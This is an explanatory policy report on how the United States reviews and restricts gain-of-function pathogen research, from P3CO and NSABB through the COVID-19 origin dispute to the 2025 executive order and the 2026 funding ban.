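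GAO could not judge whether the reviewers had the right expertise because of the secrecy about them. It did not fault P3CO on independence, because internal committees handled the referrals. That seems generous, since White House guidance suggested putting such reviews in offices that do not report to the head of the body proposing to fund the research. The HHS group met that standard, but NIAID's committee apparently did not.

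Privately funded research was a larger gap. P3CO applied only to grant applications, and HHS oversaw other laboratories only if they handled pathogens on a separate list of regulated agents. White House officials could not tell the auditors how much research on enhanced pathogens was privately funded.

GAO recommended that HHS define the phrase and publish more about its reviewers and their methods. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. As of December 2025, HHS had not done either, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

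### The changing membership of NSABB

NSABB advised the government on what the rules should be but did not review proposals under P3CO. Its membership was public, so much of the argument about who should judge virologists focused on it.

The board's original charter gave it a more practical job, which was to help universities assess the danger of experiments they were unsure about. *Trust, but Verify* (Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the board advised on only a handful of projects, each time after the researchers had finished and were waiting to publish. In 2012, after the dispute over the H5N1 papers, the government removed this role from the charter. That left universities without a central place to take hard questions before an experiment began, when advice would have been most useful. Gerald Parker, who later chaired the board, coauthored the article.

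In July 2014 NIH told 11 of the 23 original members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that it no longer needed them, according to *Updating The Cambridge Working Group* (2014), a post on a blog about influenza. The next day the Cambridge Working Group, which wanted the riskiest experiments curtailed, published its statement, which three of the dismissed members had signed.

| Date | Membership | Background |
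|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 11 of the 23 original members dismissed | Those leaving included the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, and Paul Keim of Northern Arizona University |
| January 2023 | 13 members | Four had medical, veterinary or pharmacy degrees, six had other PhDs, and three had other qualifications |

The original members had served since 2005, and any large turnover after nine years would have removed some well-known people, though the timing looks bad. Osterholm left along with Casadevall and Imperiale, who saw benefits in the research, so the dismissals do not fit a simple story of virologists taking over the board.

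By 2023 the board was fairly mixed. Its members included Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher, and Alex John London, a philosopher who worked on ethics. Three members presented the board's draft recommendations that January: Parker, a veterinarian and associate dean at Texas A&M University; Syra Madad, who ran the special pathogens programme of New York City's public hospitals; and Dennis Metzger, a retired professor of immunology. Wain-Hobson, a long-standing opponent of the flu experiments, complained in *Biosomething* that the board had consisted mainly of university professors with little experience of managing risk. His complaint differs from the usual one because it could apply even to a board drawn from several disciplines, if few of its members had worked in preventing accidents.

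### Should virologists judge virology?

The main argument for giving practitioners a large part in review is that they have the relevant knowledge. As Medical Xpress' *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013) put it in the usual form, researchers are often best placed to see how others might misuse their work and to propose ways of reducing the risk. P3CO's criteria, for example, require reviewers to decide whether a safer method would answer a question equally well. To do that, they have to know what the safer methods can do, and a lawyer or an ethicist would have to rely on someone else's judgment. Snyder and colleagues add that rules written without the people they affect tend to be burdensome and ineffective.

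Outsiders reply that virologists have too much in common with the people they would be judging. Virologists who study how flu spreads apply to the same few funders and review one another's papers, and some have trained together or are friends. A reviewer who rejects a colleague's project may also be setting a precedent against their own work. Even honest reviewers can be biased, because people who have spent their careers on a subject are likely to think it valuable and to trust the precautions they use every day.

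Smith and Kamradt-Scott argued that scientists, like most interest groups, prefer to regulate themselves, and that they define relevant expertise narrowly when it suits them. This is the kind of boundary work Gieryn described. They wanted review panels to include social scientists, and openly said that they would include political science because of their own profession. This would give their discipline more influence.

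Susan Ehrlich, a retired Arizona appeals judge, pointed out in *H5N1* (2014) that NIAID had paid for both H5N1 studies and that its director was a non-voting member of NSABB when the board debated publishing them. She argued that an agency that has found research important enough to fund has a stake in seeing the results published, and she wanted the funder's representative to have only a limited part in such discussions.

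These arguments rest on incentives and particular episodes, and neither article measured how reviewers' ties affected their decisions. P3CO's record cannot show this either, because three cases are too few to reveal a pattern and the reviewers were anonymous officials. The panel asked for changes or precautions in all three projects, though it also accepted each at least in part, which may look lenient. A proper test would give the same proposals to panels with and without virologists and compare their decisions.

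The evidence from the earlier disputes is mixed and suggests that a stake in the research does not determine a scientist's view of it. Fouchier's estimate of the risk in his own laboratory was millions of times lower than his critics', as one would expect if researchers are optimistic about their own precautions. But the molecular biologists who wrote the first recombinant DNA rules made them too strict, and several of the best-known critics of the H5N1 experiments were microbiologists.

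Practitioners have a stronger claim to know best about whether an experiment is feasible than about its benefits. When GAO reviewed the literature from 2019 to 2024, it found broad agreement that the experiments had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but no agreement on how far they had led directly to vaccines or treatments. According to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, GAO's sources were also divided over the work's use in preparing for pandemics, as Fouchier and his critics had been. Virologists can say what an experiment is likely to reveal, but whether health officials could use the result is partly for those officials to judge, and expertise in virology doesn't settle whether the benefit justifies a risk to everyone else.

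### NSABB's recommendations of 2023

In February 2022, NIH asked NSABB to review P3CO and the separate rules on dual-use research. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) record 13 draft recommendations, which would have brought much more research under review.

The board's most important proposal was to change the definition of the pathogens covered. Under P3CO, a pathogen had to be likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The new definition would cover pathogens that were at least moderately transmissible, at least moderately virulent, or both, provided they were also likely to pose a severe threat to public health, health systems or national security. A virus that spread very easily but killed only a small share of the people it infected could fall outside the old definition but meet the new one if it was likely to overwhelm hospitals.

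The board also wanted to:

- end the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work, with a fast review for urgent projects;
- make researchers and their universities responsible for identifying risky proposals;
- apply the dual-use rules to any human, animal or plant pathogen, where the existing policy listed 15 agents and toxins;
- publish a summary of the reasoning behind funding decisions;
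- cover all such research in the United States, whoever paid for it.

NSABB had already asked the government in 2016 to consider ways of covering privately funded work, without result. The new text also kept the words "reasonably anticipated", which GAO had criticised nine days before the meeting.

The board approved the report on 27 January with minor changes (Dev, *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework*). The day before, 150 virologists had published a commentary against excessive regulation, warning that cumbersome rules would bring "unwarranted constraints on pandemic preparation and response" (quoted in Zimmer and Mueller, *New York Times*, 2023). Seema Lakdawala, a virologist at Emory University, told the board that more regulation could interfere with efforts to track the bird flu then killing millions of chickens.

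Other virologists made similar points at the meeting. Jeremy Kamil of Louisiana State University said the largest new viral threats came from nature, and urged great caution about ending the exclusion for surveillance. Kari Debbink of Johns Hopkins said virologists already took the risks seriously and followed several layers of rules. She wanted working scientists to help write any changes, and warned against requirements that would cut ties with foreign researchers who do not work under American standards.

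The fear of delay had some basis. The first two P3CO projects went to HHS in 2018 and were not funded until 2019, and the board's definition would have sent many more proposals to HHS. The fast review would have helped only if HHS had enough staff to run it. The argument about surveillance was weaker, because the new definition still applied only to research expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Collecting and sequencing samples from dead chickens would not normally do that. The change would have had more effect on laboratory tests of whether a newly found mutation was dangerous, which are among the experiments that most need outside review.

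Biosecurity specialists were mostly pleased. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had sent the board its own proposals with 29 other signatories the previous summer, commended the draft in its *Response to the NSABB Document* (2023). Its director, Thomas Inglesby, asked the board to ensure the rules covered private research and every federal agency, and to explain better how to conduct and record reviews.

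### The 2024 policy

The White House science office issued a new policy in May 2024. It put dual-use research of concern and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential under one set of rules, as NSABB had recommended. It also covered risks to agriculture, food security and the economy, in addition to human disease. Federal agencies had until May 2025 to write or update guidance for applying it.

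The policy still did not cover private laboratories that took no federal money, because it was binding only as a condition of that money (Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz, 2024, *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*). The government could not have gone much further without a new law. Wain-Hobson thought the policy was very detailed but avoided what he saw as the main question, whether anyone should do the most dangerous experiments at all.

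The new policy hardly had time to work. On 5 May 2025, the same month that agencies were due to have their guidance ready, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the policy. That July, Kuiken (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, wrote that the policies the new one was meant to replace still applied.

### Taking the decision away from the funder

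Several proposals would give the decision to a body that does not fund the research. Ehrlich suggested a presidential commission with its own staff and budget that could set its own agenda and advise agencies, universities and journals. She left open whether agencies would have to follow its advice.

Gillum and colleagues proposed a regulatory agency separate from all funders of life-sciences research. It would decide whether research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential should go ahead and on what conditions. It would also inspect high-containment laboratories, keep a national register of them, investigate accidents and take over rules now spread among several departments. To avoid a conflict of interest, it would not conduct or fund high-risk research. If Congress gave it new powers, it could cover companies as well as universities.

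They admitted that the political bias against new agencies is strong and that some interest groups would rather stay unregulated. Two of the three authors work in university research administration, and the agency would set up certification programmes for biosafety professionals, so their own field would gain from the plan. However, Canada's experience gives the plan some support. Snyder and colleagues report that Canada has a single set of enforceable rules, that its regulator normally helps laboratories correct problems before turning to penalties, and that the country remains a leader in research.

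Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act is narrower. The bill, introduced in both chambers in March 2025, would create an independent board to review federal funding for high-risk life-sciences research. Its main advantage over P3CO is that funding would require the board's approval, whereas the HHS panel could only advise. The board would be easier to set up than a new regulator because Congress would have to move fewer existing programmes. But it would have no authority over research done without federal money, so a company could do the same experiment without its approval.

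Under either plan, someone still has to choose the board's members. The American Society for Microbiology wants virologists to be required members. This is reasonable up to a point, since a board that cannot tell necessary experiments from unnecessary ones will approve some it should reject and reject some it should approve. The board can still be independent if virologists are a minority and step aside from cases in which they have an interest. NSABB's rules asked members with a conflict of interest to leave the meeting. But in a field as small as flu transmission, strict recusal rules could exclude most of the people who know the subject best.

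A board could instead call virologists as expert witnesses and let others vote. Virologists would still have influence, as Osterholm's complaint about the non-voting specialists at the 2012 H5N1 meeting suggests. A board without virologists would depend even more on their advice, and it would need to hear from specialists who disagree.

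## COVID-19 and the loss of virologists' political standing

When virologists warned NSABB against heavy regulation in January 2023, they had much less political standing than flu researchers had in 2012. Many Americans had come to think that virus research might have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and a few prominent scientists had publicly dismissed the idea after taking it seriously in private. Nobody has established where the virus, SARS-CoV-2, came from, but the damage to the field did not depend on the answer, because scientists can lose trust through the way they argue even when they are right.

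### The origin of SARS-CoV-2

The first known cases appeared in Wuhan in December 2019. One explanation is zoonosis: the virus passed to people from an animal, perhaps one sold at the city's Huanan Seafood Market. The other is a research-related incident, such as an infection at the Wuhan Institute of Virology (WIV), which studied bat coronaviruses, or on a trip to collect samples. A researcher could have caught a natural virus, so such an incident need not involve an engineered one.

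The best-known scientific evidence favours the market. In 2022 Michael Worobey of the University of Arizona and colleagues reported in *Science* that the homes of people who fell ill in December 2019 clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known link to it. Inside the market, positive samples clustered in the corner with most of the wildlife stalls. In a companion paper, Jonathan Pekar and colleagues argued that two early lineages of the virus had entered humans separately, which would fit repeated contact with infected animals better than a single accident. They later corrected errors in their calculations, which weakened the statistical support for two introductions. In 2023 a group that included Worobey and Pekar found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in samples from a stall where the virus had also been present.

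Bahry (2023), a biologist at Carleton University, replied in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* that investigators had found cases near the market because they looked there. He quoted Chinese reports of early searches for pneumonia patients, both among people with links to the market and at nearby hospitals. Worobey's group had tested for this bias by leaving out the cases nearest the market, but Bahry pointed out that removing known cases cannot reveal missed ones. By the same method, he wrote, someone could survey only New Yorkers, drop those nearest the centre and conclude that most of humanity lives around Central Park. Sampling inside the market was also uneven. Investigators sampled the blood outside one beef stall once, but in early January alone they took ten samples from the stall linked to raccoon dogs.

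Bahry's point about missed cases is sound, but it does not undermine all the evidence. As he acknowledged, some of the first patients, whom doctors noticed before the search began, had links to the market. That would fit a market origin, but it would also fit an infected visitor bringing the virus from elsewhere and spreading it in a crowded building. The raccoon dog DNA shows that susceptible animals were at the market, but nobody has found an infected one.

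The case for a laboratory incident is also circumstantial. WIV was one of the world's main centres for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2018 it joined an American-led proposal to alter such viruses, though the Pentagon's research agency rejected the proposal. But an American intelligence assessment declassified in June 2023 reported no direct evidence that the institute had held SARS-CoV-2, or a virus close enough to be its source, before the pandemic. The closest relative that WIV has disclosed shares about 96% of its genome with SARS-CoV-2, which implies decades of separate evolution.

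American intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a joint assessment dated 17 January 2025, which the campaign group obtained by suing the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Hart's blog post *The Lab-Leak Memos*, which favours the laboratory theory, quotes a less redacted copy that gives some of the confidence levels.

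| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Research-related incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Research-related incident | Low |
| CIA | Research-related incident | Low |
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Natural contact with an animal | Low in 2021; current levels not public |

Low confidence means analysts consider their information thin or doubtful, so most of these judgements are only leanings. The memo also described both explanations as plausible. President Biden's national security adviser ordered the review that changed the CIA's position, according to The Washington Times (2025), so the change was not simply the work of the incoming Trump administration. The change apparently came from a second look at existing information, according to an NBC report summarised in ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have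 Been Leaked* (2025).

Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. In the letter accompanying the memo, ODNI (2026) listed seven other agencies that had withheld information. Also in June 2026, the office published other documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which states as fact a conclusion that the agencies' joint memo had left open.

The World Health Organization's advisory group leaned towards an animal origin in June 2025, but noted that China had not shared the data the group had asked for. An animal origin seems somewhat more likely on the published evidence, and most virologists who have written on the subject agree. A laboratory incident remains a serious possibility because the Chinese records are missing.

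### Two publications in early 2020

On 19 February 2020, *The Lancet* published a statement by 27 scientists in support of colleagues in China. It condemned "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. This wording covered an ordinary laboratory accident, which nobody had yet investigated, as well as theories that deserved the name, such as the deliberate release of a weapon. The signatories, who included Peter Palese and Christian Drosten from the 2014 group Scientists for Science, declared no competing interests.

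Peter Daszak, who had organised the statement, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that had passed American grant money to WIV and worked with its scientists. Emails released later in 2020 showed that he had drafted the text and did not want readers to link it to any one organisation. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure of his interests in June 2021. Specialists already knew about the collaboration from his published papers, but most people who read about the statement in the news would not have.

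The second publication was "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", which Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research and four coauthors published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020. They argued from the virus's genome that nobody had deliberately engineered it. They also wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". According to Bahry, they had earlier suspected laboratory involvement and discussed it on a private teleconference with other virologists and the heads of NIH, NIAID and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity.

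In 2023 several journalists and a House subcommittee investigating the pandemic published messages between the authors. In early February 2020 Andersen had written that a laboratory escape was likely because scientists were already doing this kind of work. In April, a month after the paper appeared, he was still not fully convinced that laboratory culture had played no part.

Andersen and his coauthor Robert Garry told the subcommittee that they had changed their minds as evidence arrived, particularly on related viruses from pangolins, and that no official had told them what to conclude. Scientists often revise a first impression within weeks. The messages also do not refute the paper's case against deliberate engineering, which most intelligence agencies also think unlikely. The sentence about "any type" of laboratory scenario is much harder to defend, because it expressed more certainty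 than the evidence allowed and apparently more than Andersen felt.

For about a year, many journalists and fact-checkers treated the laboratory theory as debunked, and Facebook removed posts claiming that people had made the virus. Scientists helped reverse this in May 2021, when 18 of them wrote in *Science* that both theories remained viable. They included Lipsitch and Relman, long-standing critics of the flu experiments, but also Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher who had worked with WIV, and Worobey, who went on to lead the market study.

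### EcoHealth Alliance and its debarment

In 2014 NIAID gave EcoHealth a grant to study the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people, and EcoHealth passed roughly $600,000 to WIV over the following years. The grant never went through P3CO review. NIH ended it in April 2020, shortly after President Trump promised to stop American money going to the institute. HHS's inspector general later found that NIH had not followed proper procedure in ending the grant, which supports scientists who called the decision political. The same audit found that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the research adequately.

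EcoHealth's most damaging lapse concerned a progress report it submitted nearly two years late. The report described an experiment in which mice infected with an altered bat coronavirus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said the grant's terms required EcoHealth to report such a result immediately, while EcoHealth maintained that it had already reported the result in an earlier progress report. NIH also said the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic.

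In 2023, after WIV failed to hand over laboratory records, HHS barred it from federal funding for ten years. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024, and in January 2025 debarred EcoHealth and Daszak for five years. HHS imposed these penalties for poor supervision and reporting, and did not find that the grant had caused the pandemic.

The Biden administration imposed all of them, the last days before it left office. When Daszak testified to the House subcommittee in May 2024, Democrats joined Republicans in criticising him.

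### "Virology under the Microscope"

On 26 January 2023, the day before NSABB approved its proposals for wider review, 156 virologists published a defence of their field. In *Virology under the Microscope*, Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues (2023) feared that hearings in the new Congress would discredit virologists and lead to laws that made it harder to respond to new viruses. Lakdawala, Kamil and Debbink, who raised concerns with NSABB that week, were among the authors. So were Casadevall and Imperiale, who had signed the Cambridge Working Group's 2014 call to curtail the riskiest experiments.

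The authors wrote that both explanations of the pandemic were plausible, but zoonosis had the strongest support and there was "no compelling evidence" for the laboratory theory. They said most virologists had been open-minded on the question. They complained that people had come to treat gain-of-function research as a synonym for recklessness, and listed 22 examples of useful work, from insulin production to a dengue vaccine. They called existing oversight of the most dangerous experiments stringent. They accepted that some experiments carry more risk than benefit and that there must be ways to prevent them, but said such decisions "should not be legislated". They wanted scientists with the relevant expertise to make the decisions and Congress to oversee the process.

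The list of benefits is a good example of boundary work. Only two of the 22 examples, the H5N1 studies and an experiment with a bat coronavirus, come from the research that critics wanted to restrict. The other 20 support a fair warning to legislators that a careless definition could stop valuable medicine, but they are not evidence that the disputed experiments are worth the risk. The praise for existing oversight was also poorly timed, since GAO had criticised P3CO about a week earlier.

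The commentary appeared simultaneously in *mBio*, *mSphere* and the *Journal of Virology*. ASM publishes all three, and its journals' editors-in-chief were among the authors. A professional society can reasonably print its members' opinions, and ASM labelled this one a commentary. But it reached mostly people who already agreed, and a sceptical member of Congress could easily have taken it for a trade association's statement.

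*mBio* also printed Bahry's reply that April. He objected most to the claim of open-mindedness. He argued that scientists had helped to present the laboratory theory as a conspiracy theory in 2020, and that denying this in 2023 would only deepen the distrust. He also checked the four references behind the claim that zoonosis had the strongest support. One was an article by Relman, who had instead written that nobody could confidently rule any scenario in or out. The other three came from a network of coauthors linked to "Proximal Origin". Independent support would have persuaded more doubters, though shared authorship does not make those papers wrong.

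Bahry called adenovirus-based COVID-19 vaccines a red herring as an example of the benefits of gain-of-function research, because "there was never any concern of a Johnson & Johnson pandemic". None of the listed experiments that created or enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen had led to an approved product. He thought the real benefit of such experiments was basic knowledge with unpredictable uses, and that researchers who believe this justifies the risk should tell the public so. An approved product is a hard test for research meant to identify threats, but the virologists had themselves listed approved products as benefits.

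About 120 members of the Australasian Virology Society disagreed. In their *Statement in Support of* the American commentary, Speck, Mackenzie and colleagues (2023) agreed that the evidence best supported a zoonotic origin and wrote that virology needed no additional legislative controls. They cited a 2022 Australian government review that had found the country's oversight robust. The review may well be right about Australia, but it has little bearing on the gaps GAO had found in the United States.

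### Congressional inquiries and a guilty plea

The House subcommittee's final report, more than 500 pages long, concluded in December 2024 that the virus had most likely come from a laboratory in Wuhan. The subcommittee's Democratic members did not accept that the inquiry had settled where the virus came from. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a page that begins with an attack on "Proximal Origin".

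The main inquiry then moved to the Senate. In May 2026 James Erdman, a CIA officer, told the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the agency's scientific analysts had concluded the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, and that this conclusion had been hidden from the public. *Reporting Blackout on CIA Whistleblower Underlines Why I Don't Trust Legacy Media*, a post on the Disinformation Chronicle, a blog sympathetic to Erdman, quotes his further claim that Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director until 2022, had steered intelligence officials towards a "conflicted list" of experts, including the "Proximal Origin" authors. In his statement to the committee, Erdman called himself a whistleblower and said he wanted to support the administration's order to end dangerous gain-of-function research.

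Documents give some support to one of Erdman's claims. He had said that a national laboratory's May 2020 report found the conditions for a leak present at WIV, and that officials left the report out of their public assessments that year. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* identifies it as a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report, now released with large redactions. Conditions for an accident are not evidence that one happened, but the public debate would have been better informed if officials had included the report.

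The charge about experts is harder to judge because almost any list of qualified people would have included some who had received money from NIAID, the main American funder of coronavirus research. Osterholm had complained of a similar problem in 2012, when NSABB relied on flu researchers to tell it how dangerous flu research was. Intelligence officials could have reduced the problem by also consulting scientists who took the laboratory theory seriously.

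Fauci appeared before the committee in July 2026 and repeatedly invoked his right against self-incrimination. *Former Fauci adviser pleads guilty in MD* (Raymond, 2026) reports that he accused the committee's chairman, Rand Paul, of an "unhinged" campaign to have him imprisoned. The committee voted in August to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress. As of that month, prosecutors had not charged him.

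David Morens, a senior adviser in Fauci's office from 2006 to 2022, pleaded guilty to conspiracy on 18 August 2026. Outlook India's *Former Fauci Adviser Pleads Guilty To Concealing Federal COVID Records* reports that he admitted using his private email to evade public-records laws while he worked to restore the bat coronavirus grant and to counter the claim of a laboratory leak. One of his co-conspirators sent him wine, and Morens proposed to "deserve" it by writing a medical journal commentary in favour of a natural origin. The plea shows that an official at the agency funding the research secretly helped one side of the argument and conspired to take gifts for doing so, but it does not establish where the virus came from.

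### Trust in scientists

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The figures below combine those who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", and group people who lean towards a party with its supporters.

| Date | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 87% | 91% | 85% |
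| October 2023 | 73% | 86% | 61% |
| October 2024 | 76% | 88% | 66% |

The gap between the parties grew from 6 percentage points to 25 and then narrowed slightly. Before the pandemic, conservatives had already gone from having the most trust in science of any political group in 1974 to having the least by 2010, according to the sociologist Gordon Gauchat.

Pew's question does not mention virologists, and most respondents probably could not distinguish a virologist from an epidemiologist or a public-health official. Republicans who lost confidence may have been reacting to school closures, masks or vaccine mandates. Most of the fall in confidence had happened by the end of 2021, before the release of Andersen's messages and the worst of EcoHealth's troubles, so those events cannot have caused most of it.

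People who believe the virus came from a laboratory do not necessarily distrust scientists. In an Economist/YouGov poll in early 2023, about two-thirds of Americans, including roughly half of Democrats, thought it had probably come from a Chinese laboratory. But Democrats' confidence in scientists stayed high. The surveys therefore show that virologists faced a less trusting Republican Party, but not how much virologists' own conduct had contributed to that distrust.

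### State bans and threats

Florida passed the first state ban in May 2023. Its law prohibits research "reasonably likely" to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, whoever pays for it, so it covers the private laboratories that P3CO did not. The state health department can sue to stop violations. Florida seems to have had little research of this kind, so the ban probably affected few scientists there.

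Wisconsin had more at stake, because Kawaoka's laboratory is at the state university in Madison. Republican legislators introduced a bill in 2023 to ban gain-of-function research on potentially pandemic pathogens at the state's colleges and universities. The university opposed the bill, which failed in 2024. The contrast between the two states suggests that virologists could still defend themselves where a large institution supported them, though two cases are too few to prove it.

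Many scientists also faced personal attacks. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and about 15% reported death threats. The respondents were volunteers from several disciplines, so the figure does not measure how common threats were among virologists. That year the Belgian virologist Marc Van Ranst had to move his family to a safe house after a heavily armed soldier threatened him. Van Ranst was a target because he had supported lockdowns and vaccination. He had no part in the dispute over Wuhan. Such threats probably discouraged some virologists from speaking in public, which left the field's defence to people already involved in that dispute.

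### Political campaign or scientists' own conduct

Some commentators think virologists lost their standing mainly because politicians set out to destroy it. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Resurrecting a discredited theory on COVID’s origin, DOJ indicts an ex-Fauci aide* (2026) argued that the case against Morens was an attempt to revive the laboratory theory and had nothing to do with email rules. It noted that the administration itself faced 110 lawsuits for ignoring or delaying public records requests. In NPR's *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* (2026), Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called prosecuting scientists "a classic authoritarian tactic", though she would not discuss Morens or Fauci specifically.

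A Boston lawyer with no part in the case told NPR that the charges against Morens looked solid, and the guilty plea supports him. The column was therefore wrong that the case had nothing to do with records, though it may have been right that prosecutors pursued it for political reasons.

The scale of the cuts to NIH research makes the idea of a campaign more plausible, because the actions of a few virologists in 2020 cannot explain cuts that large. According to an open letter from NIH employees that the column cites, the agency terminated 2,100 research grants worth $9.5 billion between Trump's inauguration and June 2025.

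But a political campaign does not explain the undisclosed interests behind the *Lancet* statement, the overconfident sentence in "Proximal Origin" or EcoHealth's late report. Republican politicians would probably have attacked virologists without these lapses, since they were already angry about lockdowns. The lapses made the attacks more credible, and EcoHealth lost the support of Democrats as well because of its own lapses. Most virologists had no part in any of them, and none of the five "Proximal Origin" authors signed the 2023 commentary, but the restrictions that followed applied to the whole field.

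## The 2025 executive order and the 2026 funding ban

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research and required officials to write a permanent policy. That policy, released in July 2026, turned the suspension into a ban. Microbiologists objected to both measures but had won few changes by the autumn of 2026.

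### The order of May 2025

In the order, Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous experiments with too little oversight and of paying for research in China. The Biden administration's 2024 policy was due to take effect the day after the order. Universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), and two days after the order NIH withdrew its instructions for applying it.

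The order's definition of DGOF has two parts that fit together badly. The first describes research on an infectious agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", meaning its ability to cause disease or spread. The second covers work that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, including resistance to useful drugs. But a bacterium that becomes resistant to an antibiotic may spread no faster and cause the same disease as before, only harder to treat. Taken seriously, the first part would therefore exclude most research on drug resistance, but an official who started from the list of outcomes would stop much of it.

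Agencies had to end funding for DGOF research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in any other country with inadequate oversight. In the United States they had to suspend it until the new policy was ready. The order let agency heads make exceptions if they reported them to the White House science office. NIH chose to make none. Its *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 18 June, stated that the agency would not accept requests for exceptions, and gave scientists until 30 June to search their own projects for anything NIH staff had missed.

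The science office had 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to produce the new policy. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The suspensions were to last at least until the policy was complete, so the delay did not hurt the government but kept the affected laboratories waiting.

### The tuberculosis projects

By late July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to a count by Treatment Action Group (2025), a New York organisation that campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C. NIH had marked 12 of the tuberculosis awards under the outcome concerning drug resistance. Matthew Memoli, NIH's deputy director, had also sent the White House a list of another 172 awards that the agency might suspend.

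In most of the suspended tuberculosis studies, researchers were looking for genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or escape the immune system. In some, they were trying to weaken it. Treatment Action Group also cited a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies after NIH's own reviewers judged them safe. If that is right, the agency's specialists read the order more narrowly than its leaders did.

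The group exists to promote this kind of research, so its view of the suspensions was predictable, but its main argument is a good one. Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, and drug-resistant strains already circulate widely among patients. A worker who caught a resistant strain in a laboratory could become seriously ill and infect others, which is a reason for strict precautions, but the danger is much smaller than that of a new flu virus to which nobody has immunity. Roughly half of the suspensions affected tuberculosis research, a field that had taken almost no part in the dispute over pandemic viruses.

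### Seven outcomes

Seven outcomes can bring research under the 2026 ban, provided the work could also have significant negative consequences for society:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. weakening a useful immune response or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
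5. changing the species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

A footnote adds mirror organisms to the first outcome. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Some biologists fear that immune systems would not recognise them.

Simon Wain-Hobson traced most of the list to the Fink Report, a 2004 National Academies study. Earlier American rules on dual-use research used a very similar list, but they sent matching experiments to extra review and did not cover tuberculosis. The new policy uses the list to decide which research the government will not fund.

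The officials who wrote the policy also changed the order's wording in three ways, all of which widen the ban. They dropped the sentence about pathogenicity and transmissibility, which had been the best argument for not restricting drug-resistance research. They covered research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, as well as research that seeks or achieves one. They also extended the sixth outcome, which had applied only to people, to include animals and plants.

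Other parts of the policy help researchers. The order left "significant societal consequences" undefined, but the policy gives examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the harm the project might do.

The most important concession is a second category called "potential DGOF", for research that "could potentially result" in a listed outcome and could also have the same serious consequences. Agencies can fund such a project once an independent board has confirmed that it is not DGOF. Under the order, NIH had stopped the projects it flagged.

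Agencies may not fund any life-sciences research in a country of concern, however harmless the experiment. The same ban covers research elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The government had until mid-November to draw up the list of names, so in the meantime scientists had to guess which foreign partners they could keep.

### From the investigator to the review board

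A scientist who cannot attest that a project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF must take it to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people who know enough biology to judge the work and have no conflict of interest. The government encourages universities to include local residents but does not require it. The committee and the scientist write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before applying for funding. A separate university official certifies that the application is truthful.

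If an agency wants to fund a potential DGOF project, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. These go to the board, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. The board has at most 30 days for urgent work that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

One board will serve the whole government. Its members must cover:

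- molecular biology, microbiology and clinical medicine;
- biosafety, biosecurity, biodefence and cybersecurity;
- medical countermeasures for people and animals;
- law enforcement, national security and the federal rules on the most dangerous pathogens;
- ethics, public health policy and preparedness for outbreaks in people and in agriculture.

Virology is not on the list, but microbiology normally includes it, so virologists could sit on the board, though they would be a small minority. The board must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, whereas HHS kept its P3CO reviewers anonymous. It must also report on its recommendations every year, so the public may learn about proposals it advised against.

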